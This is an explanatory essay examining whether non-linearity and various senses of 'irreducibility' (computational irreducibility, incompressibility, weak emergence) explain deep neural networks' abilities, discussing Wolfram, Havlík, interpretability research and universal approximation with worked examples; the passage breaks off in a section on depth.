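# Do non-linearity and irreducible complexity explain what deep networks can do?

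## What do "non-linear" and "irreducible" mean for a neural network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple functions applied one after another. Such networks translate between languages, recognise objects in photographs and write computer programs, although nobody wrote down the rules for doing so. Each step is elementary arithmetic, but the whole is very hard to follow. Some writers, including the philosopher Vladimír Havlík in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), think this is because the behaviour of the whole does not reduce to the behaviour of the parts, and that this irreducibility is why networks can do so much. The term "non-linear" in their argument has one exact meaning, but "irreducible" has at least five that are easy to confuse, and whether these writers are right depends a good deal on which one is meant.

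### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight (a number that sets how strongly that input counts), adds the products together, usually with a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed its predecessor in 1943 and showed that networks of such units could perform every logical function, though their networks did not learn. The most common activation functions today include ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and S-shaped curves such as the sigmoid and tanh. A layer is a row of neurons that take the same inputs. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, and a network with several layers is called "deep".

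The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them, usually by gradient descent. This method needs a loss, a single number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed the same. The training program moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more examples. For example, a network might have a single weight w that multiplies its input, and the desired output for the input 2 might be 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope there is −16, so w should go up. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 1.8, which brings the output to 3.6 and the squared error down to 5.76. Training a large language model repeats this for billions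 of weights at once.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers. Each layer takes this list as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the list becomes a running sum, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. For each token, an attention layer computes how relevant each earlier token is and adds in a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately and are small networks of the kind just described, with an activation function in the middle. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Although the layers' contributions are added together, they are not independent, because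 what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers have put into the stream.

### Why linear layers collapse into one

A function f is a linear map if applying it to a weighted sum of inputs gives the same weighted sum of their outputs: f(au + bv) = a·f(u) + b·f(v). If the input doubles, so does the output. Adding a constant makes the map affine, which doesn't materially affect what follows. Before the activation function, a layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. This is a linear map, and it can be written as a matrix, a grid of the layer's weights. Here are two layers of two neurons each, without activation functions. A holds the weights of the first layer, B holds those of the second, and BA is the product of the two matrices.

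```
A = [  1  -1 ]     B = [ 1  1 ]     BA = [ 0   0 ]
    [ -1   1 ]         [ 1  0 ]          [ 1  -1 ]
```

Given the input (3, 1), the first layer outputs 3 − 1 = 2 and −3 + 1 = −2. The second layer turns these into 2 + (−2) = 0 and 2. The single matrix BA gives (0, 2) in one step, and it matches the two layers on every other input because B(Ax) = (BA)x. Any further linear layers could be combined in the same way. As Havlík points out, it would not matter how many hidden layers such a network had.

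With a ReLU between the two layers, the input (3, 1) still gives (2, −2) after the first layer, but the ReLU changes this to (2, 0), and the final output is (2, 2). The input (1, 3) gives (−2, 2), then (0, 2), then (2, 0). The two inputs add up to (4, 4), for which the network outputs (0, 0). A linear map with those two outputs would give (2, 2) + (2, 0) = (4, 2), so no matrix can replace this network. Adding a constant wouldn't help either, because the network outputs zeros for an input of zeros, so the constant would have to be zero.

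The ReLU prevents the collapse because which neuron it switches off depends on the input. When the first number is larger, the second neuron outputs zero and the network behaves like one matrix, but it behaves like a different matrix when the second number is larger. The network's first output is the distance between its two inputs, which no linear map can compute.

We learn very little about a function from knowing that it is non-linear, because the term covers every function that fails the definition of linearity above. Squaring a number and rounding it are both non-linear.

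### What interpretability looks for

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. The most ambitious branch of this research is mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes its goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode (a program written out for human readers). To write such a specification, researchers need to know what the parts are.

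Interpretability researchers most often look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents in its internal activity, such as a passage being in French or a picture containing a wheel. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap a little.

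For example, suppose two neurons have to represent three features. Their possible activity forms a plane, on which we can draw three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, one for each feature. When only the first feature is present, measuring the activity along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½. The activation function, a ReLU, sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. When two features are present together, the readings after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0, so both features come out too weak. The scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. The toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, which Bereska and Gavves describe, also compresses features linearly and then applies a ReLU to the output.

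A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to separate overlapping features. It is trained to express the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, which can contain many more features than the first network has neurons. Researchers then check which inputs activate each feature and try to work out what it represents. A circuit is a set of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. It resembles a few lines of code in which the features are the variables.

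### Five meanings of "irreducible"

The phrase "irreducible complexity" also appears in an argument against evolution, which has nothing to do with the matter here.

The weakest meaning is that the behaviour of the whole is non-additive, i.e. not the sum of what its parts contribute separately. If a square field is ten metres on a side, ten more metres of width add 100 square metres, and so do ten more metres of length, but both changes together add 300. The formula for area, length times width, fully explains this. The two-layer network with the ReLU is non-additive in the same easily explained way. An untrained network with random weights is also non-additive but can do nothing useful, so non-additivity alone is a poor explanation of ability.

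Something is indecomposable if nobody can divide it into parts, understand the parts separately and then put them together. This is a much stronger condition than non-additivity. A mechanical watch does not keep time without its escapement (the part that releases the gears one tick at a time), so the contributions of its parts don't simply add up, yet a watchmaker can explain the spring, the gears and the escapement one by one. Anyone who claims that something is indecomposable also has to say what kind of part they mean. For example, 97 is prime, so it cannot be divided into smaller whole-number factors, but it can be divided into a sum, such as 90 + 7. Similarly, a network's computation that makes no sense neuron by neuron may still make sense when divided into features.

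Interpretability researchers use "irreducible" in a similar sense. Bereska and Gavves report that Engels and colleagues (2024) define a feature as irreducible if it cannot be split either into statistically independent patterns or into patterns that never occur together. These features are the basic units at which an analysis stops. Finding them would be a success for efforts to take a network apart, so the phrase "irreducible feature" in a technical paper is not evidence that networks resist analysis.

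A third meaning is incompressibility. An object is incompressible if it has no description much shorter than itself. The length of its shortest description is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the programming language used for the description changes this length by at most a fixed amount. A record of ten thousand tosses of a fair coin is almost certainly incompressible, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand of these records can have a description more than ten binary digits shorter than the record itself.

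The binary digits of pi look much like coin tosses. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the ratio of ones to zeros in the first 40 trillion is about 0.9999998. Yet a program of a few lines can generate any number of digits given enough time, so pi is extremely compressible. Looking random, even under heavy statistical testing, therefore doesn't prove that something lacks a short description, and this also applies to the billions of numbers in a trained network.

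### Shortcuts, and the lack of them

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run its steps. The idea is Wolfram's, and his *A New Kind of Science* contrasts it with traditional science's usual assumption that anyone who knows a system's rules can predict it fairly easily. His favourite examples are cellular automata. In the simplest of these, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule sets its next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Each rule has a number that encodes its table of outcomes.

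Rule 254 turns a cell black if it or either neighbour is black. Two black neighbours have no more effect than one, so the rule is non-additive, but its future is trivial to predict. A single black cell becomes a solid band that grows by one cell on each side at every step. Rule 30's table is just as short, but from a single black cell it produces a centre column that looks random. Wolfram has offered prizes for answers to three questions about that column. One is whether computing its nth cell requires effort that grows at least in proportion to n. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates, and nobody knows how much faster another method could be.

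The Thue–Morse sequence, by contrast, starts from 0 and grows by repeatedly replacing 0 with 01 and 1 with 10. It never settles into a repeating cycle, but any term can be found from its position, counting from zero. The term is 1 if the position written in binary has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Position one million has seven ones, so its term is 1. A machine with two internal states can apply this rule. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of the same simple type, reading the position from its last binary digit to its first, would need at least 8,191 states to produce the centre column of rule 30. This excludes the easiest kind of shortcut but, as the paper notes, does not settle the prize questions.

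Incompressibility and computational irreducibility are different properties, and a sequence can have either without the other. The centre column of rule 30 has a very short description (the rule and the starting cell), but there may be no shortcut for computing it. The record of coin tosses has no short description, but anyone who has the list can look up toss 7,000 without reading the earlier ones.

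"No faster than running the steps" is still vague, because a method might follow steps slightly different from the original ones. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a formal definition, which *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) states more plainly. It uses a step-by-step machine, which writes down f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). A function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) has to pass through results close to all of these values. A result is "close" if a further calculation can turn it into the true value in at most about one nth of the fastest step-by-step machine's total running time. It follows that no machine can compute f(n) faster than the fastest step-by-step machine. However, nobody had shown that any particular function meets the definition. Zwirn lists several candidates and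 calls the existence of computationally irreducible functions an open mathematical problem.

The term "irreducible" is also hard to apply to networks because its definition concerns what happens as n grows without limit, whereas a single pass through a trained network has a fixed number of layers. It applies more clearly to processes that run for many steps, such as training or writing a long text one token at a time.

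### Weak emergence

The fifth meaning comes from philosophy, where writers on emergence try to explain how large-scale behaviour can depend entirely on small-scale events and still be in some way independent of them. Mark Bedau offered a modest answer in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system whose parts change state according to a rule, and whose large-scale properties are made up wholly of those states. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the outside conditions (for a closed system, its starting state) "but only by simulation". Bedau rejects strong emergence, which would give the whole a causal power beyond anything its parts do, and calls the idea "uncomfortably like magic".

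His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to work out on paper. A two-by-two block, for example, never changes. But the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, spreads into a mass of debris and small travelling shapes, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. It settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

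For a network, the small scale would be the activity of its neurons and the large scale would be a capability. A capability is a kind of task that a trained network performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. Havlík needs roughly this meaning when he writes that nobody can derive a network's large-scale behaviour analytically from the activity of its neurons.

Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, treats weak emergence and computational irreducibility as the same thing. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, defines emergence as the incompressibility of a simulation process. These ideas are close, but weak emergence requires two levels of description, while computational irreducibility requires only a process and its steps. The difference matters because one process can have some large-scale properties that require simulation and others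 that do not. For example, Rule 30, started from one black cell, produces a pattern exactly 2n + 1 cells wide after n steps, because the rule blackens the next cell outward at both edges at each step. The width can therefore be worked out without running the rule, even if the centre column can't be. So even a proof that some process in a network was computationally irreducible would not show that the network's capabilities were weakly emergent.

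Some philosophers doubt that the concept of weak emergence describes anything about the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's (2013) objection that a definition based on what people can derive is about knowledge. Bedau had anticipated this objection. His definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and even an unimaginably fast calculator would have to go through the steps. If somebody discovers a shortcut, the property was never weakly emergent.

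A reader might say that this reply is sound but makes it very hard to establish that anything is weakly emergent.

Because patterns in the Game of Life can imitate any computer, we can prove that no single method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But a particular pattern, such as the R pentomino, could still have a shortcut that nobody has noticed. This happened with pi. Until the 1990s mathematicians assumed that computing the nth digit required computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute it without them, although, as Wolfram adds, the effort still grows at least in proportion to n.

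## Who says irreducibility explains what networks can do, and why?

The most ambitious attempt to explain the abilities of networks by irreducibility is Wolfram's August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, which his company's publishing arm reissued as a book (Wolfram Media, 2025). Wolfram expects that successful trained networks are typically computationally irreducible, and he thinks that training succeeds because of it, though nobody has proved that any trained network is irreducible.

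Wolfram's argument starts from his work on cellular automata, where very simple rules often produce complicated behaviour with no known shortcut for predicting it. He infers that possible programs are so varied that, for almost any task, some will happen to do it. He also thinks irreducibility helps the search for such a program. When small changes have effects that look random, a search that keeps trying them will almost always find one that helps, so it rarely gets stuck for good. Training a network is a search of this kind, and he thinks it picks out complicated behaviour that happens to fit the task rather than building a mechanism, so we shouldn't expect to find one afterwards.

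### Grids that learn by mutation

Wolfram's evidence comes mostly from what he calls rule arrays. A rule array is a grid of black and white cells in which each row is one time step, as in a cellular automaton, but each position can follow a different rule. The choice of rules corresponds to a network's weights.

In one experiment, each position in the grid followed either rule 4 or rule 146, and the task was to make a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The program repeatedly changed the rule at one random position, ran the grid again, and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It reached the target easily, and different sequences of random changes led to different grids. A few of the solutions were simple, but most were tangled patterns in which Wolfram could see no method.

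We can, however, write down a solution whose method is obvious. Under rule 4, a lone black cell stays black forever. Rule 146 turns a lone black cell white. If we fill the grid with rule 4 but put a single rule 146 in the black cell's column at the step where the pattern should end, the cell turns white, its neighbours stay white because they still follow rule 4, and the pattern ends. Wolfram knows of this solution, and remarks that random mutation doesn't normally find it. So the task doesn't require complicated behaviour, though random mutation tends to find solutions with complicated behaviour first.

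Another grid learned a numerical function with sudden jumps. The input was the position of a single black cell in the top row, and the output was the position of a black cell in the bottom row. After 50,000 mutations the grid came close to the target function, and other runs almost always succeeded too. Wolfram again found no identifiable mechanism. But his training examples included every possible top row with one black cell, which left no unseen inputs to test, so the result doesn't show a capability. He also tried top rows with several black cells, which don't represent any number and so have no correct output. The most common result was an empty bottom row, followed by the positions for 0 and 1, the values the function takes.

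His stripped-down transformer, which he also trained by random mutation, was a better test of generalisation. It generalised from a simple pattern, continuing a sine curve far beyond the training data, but it failed to continue a more complicated mathematical curve it was trained on.

Wolfram more or less says this himself. He concedes that a trained system usually won't follow an irreducible computation closely enough to get through all its steps, and that machine learning does better on the "human-like tasks" people mostly use it for. He also accepts that systems with more computational power are harder to train, because larger pieces of irreducible computation are harder to assemble through a series of small changes. He holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where shortcuts exist, but he leaves open whether the pockets in neural networks have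 anything to do with what we want to know about those networks.

These large concessions leave irreducibility as the raw material of networks, but most of the tasks that networks learn well don't require it. Whether being the raw material is enough to explain what networks can do is a question for later.

### Complicated is not the same as indecomposable

This argument starts from premises about computational irreducibility and concludes that there is no mechanism to find, which is a claim about indecomposability. Wolfram gives little argument for that step, and another of his examples shows how different the two properties are.

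Wolfram searched for the smallest grids of And and Xor operations that compute the table of rule 30. And gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and Xor gives 1 if exactly one of them is. The smallest grids have no visible structure, yet the table has only eight rows, and a short formula covers all of them: the new colour is the left cell Xor (the centre cell Or the right cell). Wolfram also built a grid by hand from a formula of this kind. We can see how that grid works, but it is considerably larger than both the smallest grids and the ones that mutation found.

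This supports him to some extent. A readable solution can take more space than an unreadable one, and a search that doesn't reward tidiness won't favor the readable one. But a function with only eight possible inputs isn't computationally irreducible, even if running rule 30 for a million steps might be. The small grids are hard to read because they have so little space.

### Do the results carry over to gradient descent?

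Random mutation is a very crude way to learn, and nobody trains large networks with it. But Wolfram also used standard methods to train an ordinary ReLU network with about 100 parameters on the same numerical function. The values inside it were hard to follow too, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to mutation. Different runs also produced different networks. However, his evidence here comes from plots of the activity of individual neurons, not features.

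The results in his own grids depended heavily on the search method. On one task, with a target lifetime of 30 steps, random mutation tried 1,705 changes, of which only 780 contributed to the final grid. He then tried steepest descent, which tests every single change and makes the best one. Starting from a uniform grid, it reached the target slowly but by a more orderly route, which he calls "mechanical". On the numerical function, the same method got stuck from almost every starting point.

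Like steepest descent, gradient descent computes which direction is downhill. Unlike either method used on the grids, it can change every weight at once by a tiny amount, and the random choice of training examples adds noise to its steps. It is hard to tell from the grids alone whether such a search should produce an orderly result or a tangled one. Wolfram himself expects some regularities to become more obvious in systems with more components, and the networks that people most want to explain have billions of weights.

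It's also unclear whether irreducibility keeps the mutating grids from getting stuck. The mutations are random anyway, and the program keeps the ones that make no difference, so it can continue changing the grid until it finds a helpful mutation. To find out how much irreducibility adds, one would have to compare the grids with an equally flexible system whose behaviour can be predicted without running every step.

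The experiments do show that a system can learn a task without acquiring a tidy mechanism. Wolfram compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones available. This fairly describes how the wall came about, but a mason could still explain why it stands up by pointing out which stones carry the weight.

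### Havlík's two levels

Havlík argues from ordinary networks rather than from grids. A network trained on pictures of cats can recognise cats that were not in those pictures. This ability belongs to the whole network and not to any one neuron or layer, which Havlík takes as a reason to call it emergent. The reason is weak on its own, because the prediction of a simple linear formula with a hundred weights also depends on all hundred without being mysterious.

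His main premise is that nobody can derive a network's abilities from its neurons. He holds that nobody can work back from the abilities to the neurons either, and calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". He also says that nobody can work out from the training data exactly what a network will learn, or work out from what it has learned which data the generalisation came from.

The downward half of this symmetry is weak evidence for irreducibility. Many different networks can recognise cats, so we can't infer a network's weights from the fact that it recognises them. We also can't infer how a pocket calculator's circuits are wired from the fact that it gives correct sums, but we don't conclude that calculators are irreducible.

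The upward half adapts Bedau's weak emergence. Havlík suggests that for networks, "simulation" should mean "realisation", so the only way to find out which abilities a network will acquire is to train it. This is quite plausible, since training is long enough for computational irreducibility to apply. But it concerns what we can predict before training, and leaves open how much we can explain afterwards. For example, we have to run the R pentomino to find out what it leaves behind, but some of what it leaves is two-by-two blocks, which are easy to understand.

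Havlík doubts that such explanations will come. He thinks that even with a more detailed account of a network's internal activity, no one could deduce its ability to generalise from a description of each neuron. Mechanistic interpretability doesn't usually attempt this, because it explains networks in terms of features and circuits, and how well it has succeeded is an empirical question.

The argument so far is that abilities are hard to derive. Havlík appeals to non-linearity and sensitivity to explain why networks have them. Non-linear activation functions do let a network learn patterns that no linear model can. He says the same non-linearity makes networks extremely sensitive to small changes, like the weather in Edward Lorenz's "butterfly effect", and concludes that this sensitivity "allows them to acquire system-level capabilities".

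A process can be sensitive to its starting point without being irreducible. Suppose we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole-number part each time. Two starting numbers that differ by a billionth will be about half a unit apart after 29 steps, so the process is very sensitive. But there is a shortcut to the result after n steps, which is to multiply the starting number by 2ⁿ and drop the whole-number part. So if sensitivity explains what networks can do, it must do so independently of irreducibility.

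### What a tiny change to one weight does

Havlík relies on an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer network to sort small pictures into ten categories. Then they trained it again with everything the same, including the order of the examples, except for one starting weight. They changed that weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, one network classified about 41% of the test pictures correctly and the other about 31%. At the end of training, the original scored 90.0% and the altered one 90.12%.

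Summers and Dinneen repeated this for a hundred runs, changing one randomly chosen weight each time. The final accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points, but pairs of networks gave different answers for 10.6% of the pictures on average. When they gave each network all new starting weights, the figures were 0.23 points and 10.7%.

Havlík correctly reports that changing one weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can matter as much as starting training again with new random weights. Starting again affects which pictures the network gets wrong, but hardly affects how well it performs overall.

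Even this effect has limits, because the networks had learned much of the same thing. If two networks each got 10% of the pictures wrong and their mistakes were independent, exactly one would be wrong on about 18% of the pictures and both would be wrong on 1%. The real networks disagreed on only 10.6%, so both must have been wrong on at least 4.7%, which is almost half of each network's errors.

Havlík's link between sensitivity and non-linearity is better supported. Summers and Dinneen found that the one-bit change altered none of a linear model's predictions but made even networks with one hidden layer diverge. Non-linearity may well be responsible for both the sensitivity and the capability, but that wouldn't mean the sensitivity produces the capability.

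There is some evidence against it. Averaging the outputs of two networks raised accuracy by about 1.8 points and also made the results less sensitive: the averaged pairs disagreed with one another on 6.9% of pictures, compared with 10.7% for single networks. Havlík could reply that averaging only helps because the two networks make different mistakes, so sensitivity provides useful variety. This is true, but the variety only helps when networks are combined, and it doesn't explain why each network already gets 90% right.

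More recently, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how long the sensitivity lasts. They copied a network at some point in training, altered one copy slightly and went on training both on the same examples in the same order, for long enough to reach similar levels of performance. They then moved in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other and checked how much the loss rose on the way. If it rises, the two networks have ended up in separate valleys of the loss. Altering a single weight at the very start was enough to cause this, but small alterations had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. The distance between the copies also didn't grow exponentially, as it would in a simple chaotic system.

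Summers and Dinneen had found that sensitivity lasts longer. When they introduced random differences after 50 of 500 passes through the data, the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as before. But their random differences continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made only one alteration. Kwok and colleagues also found that previously trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although longer initial training made some language models less stable when trained further on a new task.

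This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that sensitivity gives networks their capabilities. But the experiments are limited, because they mostly use small networks and a single overall score. A large language model has many separate skills, and some of them may depend on which random weights it started with.

### Long computations in the world's data

An earlier argument places the irreducibility in what networks learn about, not in the networks. In *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, Hoang and Guerraoui (2018) asked why networks with many layers do better than networks with few. Their answer uses Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth, roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. A record of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program just prints the record. The centre column of rule 30 is deep if there is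 no shortcut for computing it.

Some long computations become quick when many computers share the work. One computer needs about a billion steps to add a billion numbers, but enough computers can do it in 30 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Other computations seem impossible to speed up this way because each step needs the result of the last. Hoang and Guerraoui use the term "non-parallelizable logical depth" for the steps that remain however the work is shared.

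They conjecture that most real-world data and problems have a Kolmogorov complexity above a billion bits and great non-parallelizable logical depth, and that deeper networks can compute functions with more of this depth than shallower networks of the same Kolmogorov complexity. If so, programs written by hand fail because people can't write out a billion bits of rules, and shallow networks fail because they can store the rules but can't carry out enough steps in sequence. Deep networks can do both. Their layers have to be non-linear, or together they would be equivalent to a single layer.

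Of all these arguments, this one comes closest to explaining a capability. It describes what the task requires and gives a reason why one kind of machine can meet the requirement when another can't. It combines incompressibility with something close to computational irreducibility. It is also compatible with analyzing networks part by part, because a computation of a thousand steps, each of which needs the one before, may be easy to follow.

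Hardly any of this has been shown to be true, and some of the support is only suggestive. For instance, Hoang and Guerraoui point out that we can describe a photograph in a few words, such as "a beige, sad-looking cat on a laptop keyboard", and that picturing the scene takes some mental effort. But countless different photographs fit that description, so it isn't a compressed version of the original.

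Hoang and Guerraoui make a more technical argument, which involves an unsolved problem in computer science. Most researchers believe that some problems one computer can solve in a reasonable time can't be sped up enormously by adding more computers (usually written P ≠ NC). Hoang and Guerraoui reason that if this belief were false, a network should need only about 30 layers, because inputs to networks are usually smaller than a billion bits and the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. Other researchers had seen improvements with over 1,200 layers, so Hoang and Guerraoui consider the belief well supported. But even if it were false, the number of steps could grow as any fixed power of the logarithm. The square of 30 is 900 and the cube is 27,000, so improvements with 1,200 layers are weak evidence for the belief. Extra layers also add weights, which might help for other reasons.

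Hoang and Guerraoui acknowledge that non-parallelizable logical depth still needs a rigorous definition, that someone would have to prove that shallow networks can't compute functions with a lot of it, and that the depth of real data has yet to be determined. They also expect machine learning to do badly where a prediction needs a huge amount of unavoidable computation, because even a deep network takes few steps. This is close to Wolfram's concession about irreducible tasks. Later language models that write out long intermediate reasoning partly overcome this limit by running the same network many times in a row.

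### Arguments about explanation only

Other writers use similar premises to conclude only that networks will be hard to explain in detail. Someone can accept that without thinking it is why networks work, so these writers don't necessarily support the larger claim.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, compares networks to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and non-linearly. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. One sentence is about capability: "Complexity makes AIs more powerful, but less transparent." Its evidence is that more complex networks have turned out to be more powerful. But larger networks have more room for both knowledge and clutter, so this doesn't show which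 of the two makes them more powerful.

The central argument, made by Hendrycks and Hiscott, is that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation would take up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If so short an explanation existed, they argue, we could probably have built a vastly smaller model in the first place. They add that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that the risks often lie in these cases.

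This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining it at length and in parts. Nobody can hold an operating system's code in mind, and no paragraph could replace it, yet programmers understand it one module at a time. A network that can't be compressed could still be decomposed in this way.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a long list of disappointing results from interpretability research, which needs weighing separately. They still aim to understand networks, and recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They say "we" have used this approach, so they have a stake in it. One reason they give for it is that models often behave much the same after whole layers are removed. Such robustness is surprising if networks owe their abilities to extreme sensitivity.

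Peter Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) relies on computational irreducibility instead. Park thinks a future AI and its surroundings will plausibly form an irreducible system, as ecosystems seem to be. The most efficient way to find out what the AI will do in a given environment would then be to run it there, and data about its internals would offer no shortcut. Simplified models might still make reliable but limited predictions. As a warning to interpretability researchers, he cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, which he considers a failure.

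Several readers objected in replies to the essay. Erik pointed out that anyone who knows roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its individual moves without running it. Beren noted that researchers can read every weight of a network exactly and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Beth thought the argument would also imply that we can't predict people, when we do so quite well from their goals and habits. Park agreed with her. He said he had meant that intentions are hard to read from internal data alone, and that predictions based on such readings may fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

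That worry is reasonable, but it's much narrower and has little to do with why a network is capable. Park even quotes the ecologist Beckage and colleagues as saying that people can often explain a complex ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, although computational irreducibility may prevent them from predicting it.

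## What does non-linearity add, and how much of it do trained networks use?

Havlík's argument and Hoang and Guerraoui's argument both depend on non-linear layers. We can work out exactly what non-linearity adds to a very small network, but researchers can only roughly measure how much of it a large trained network uses, and some obvious ways of measuring this are misleading.

### A task that no linear model can do

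Exclusive-or, the Xor operation from Wolfram's grids, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No affine function, f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂ + c, can compute it. The sums f(0,0) + f(1,1) and f(0,1) + f(1,0) both equal a + b + 2c, but for exclusive-or the first sum is 0 and the second is 2. Rounding the output doesn't help. If we counted every output above ½ as a 1, the first sum would have to be at most 1 and the second more than 1.

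Two ReLU neurons are enough:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If both inputs are 0, this gives 0. If exactly one is 1, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the total is 1. If both are 1, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, so the total is 2 − 2 = 0. So there is at least one useful thing a network can't do without non-linearity. But we just explained the whole network in three sentences, so it is irreducible only in the weakest sense, that of being non-additive.

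A model can compute exclusive-or without a ReLU. A single neuron that squares its weighted sum can compute it as (x₁ − x₂)², and a linear model that receives the product x₁x₂ as a third input can compute it as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. In these solutions, one input changes the effect of the other. This can't happen in an affine function of x₁ and x₂, because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds the same amount to the output whatever x₂ is.

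### What one hidden layer can do

A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can imitate almost any function if it has enough neurons. The universal approximation theorem covers any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs that includes its boundary. For any margin of error, however small, some network with one hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region.

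Proofs of the theorem from around 1989 covered S-shaped activation functions. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993), Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that, under mild technical conditions, the theorem holds if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial.

Some non-linearities, such as polynomials, are not enough for a single layer. If every neuron squares its total, a weighted sum of the neurons is a polynomial of degree two, however many neurons we add. Such a network can compute exclusive-or, but it can't follow a wave with many peaks.

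ReLU neurons succeed because each one can add a bend to the function. With one input, 50 neurons can produce 50 straight pieces. If the pieces divide the interval from 0 to 1 equally and meet the curve x² at their ends, they stay within 0.0001 of it.

The theorem leaves out how large the network has to be. Extending the same method to more inputs, with each input divided into 50 parts, gives 125,000 cells for three inputs and nearly 10¹⁷ for ten. Many functions need far fewer neurons because of their particular properties, but the theorem treats all continuous functions alike.

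It also leaves out how anyone would find the right weights. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023) reviews the theory of this problem. Finding the best possible weights for a ReLU network is NP-hard even when the network has no hidden neurons, so no known method is fast in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. This result is about finding the best possible fit even for worst-case data, while practitioners accept a good fit to ordinary data.

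Brand and colleagues report that the problem is also intractable for networks of purely linear neurons, if the networks can have any pattern of connections and any number of neurons. This is because weights in successive layers multiply one another. A network with one linear neuron in each of two layers computes w₂w₁x, so doubling both weights quadruples the output. Training can therefore be a non-linear process even when the trained network is a linear map.

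Finally, the universal approximation theorem doesn't specify which function a network will learn. Many networks can fit all the training examples yet give different outputs on other inputs. A large enough lookup table can also approximate any continuous function, but filling in half of its rows doesn't put sensible values in the rest. A capability requires good outputs on new inputs, and universal approximation gives no reason to expect them.

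### What depth adds

Depth can save an enormous number of neurons. The standard example is the tent map, which two ReLU neurons can compute for inputs from 0 to 1:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

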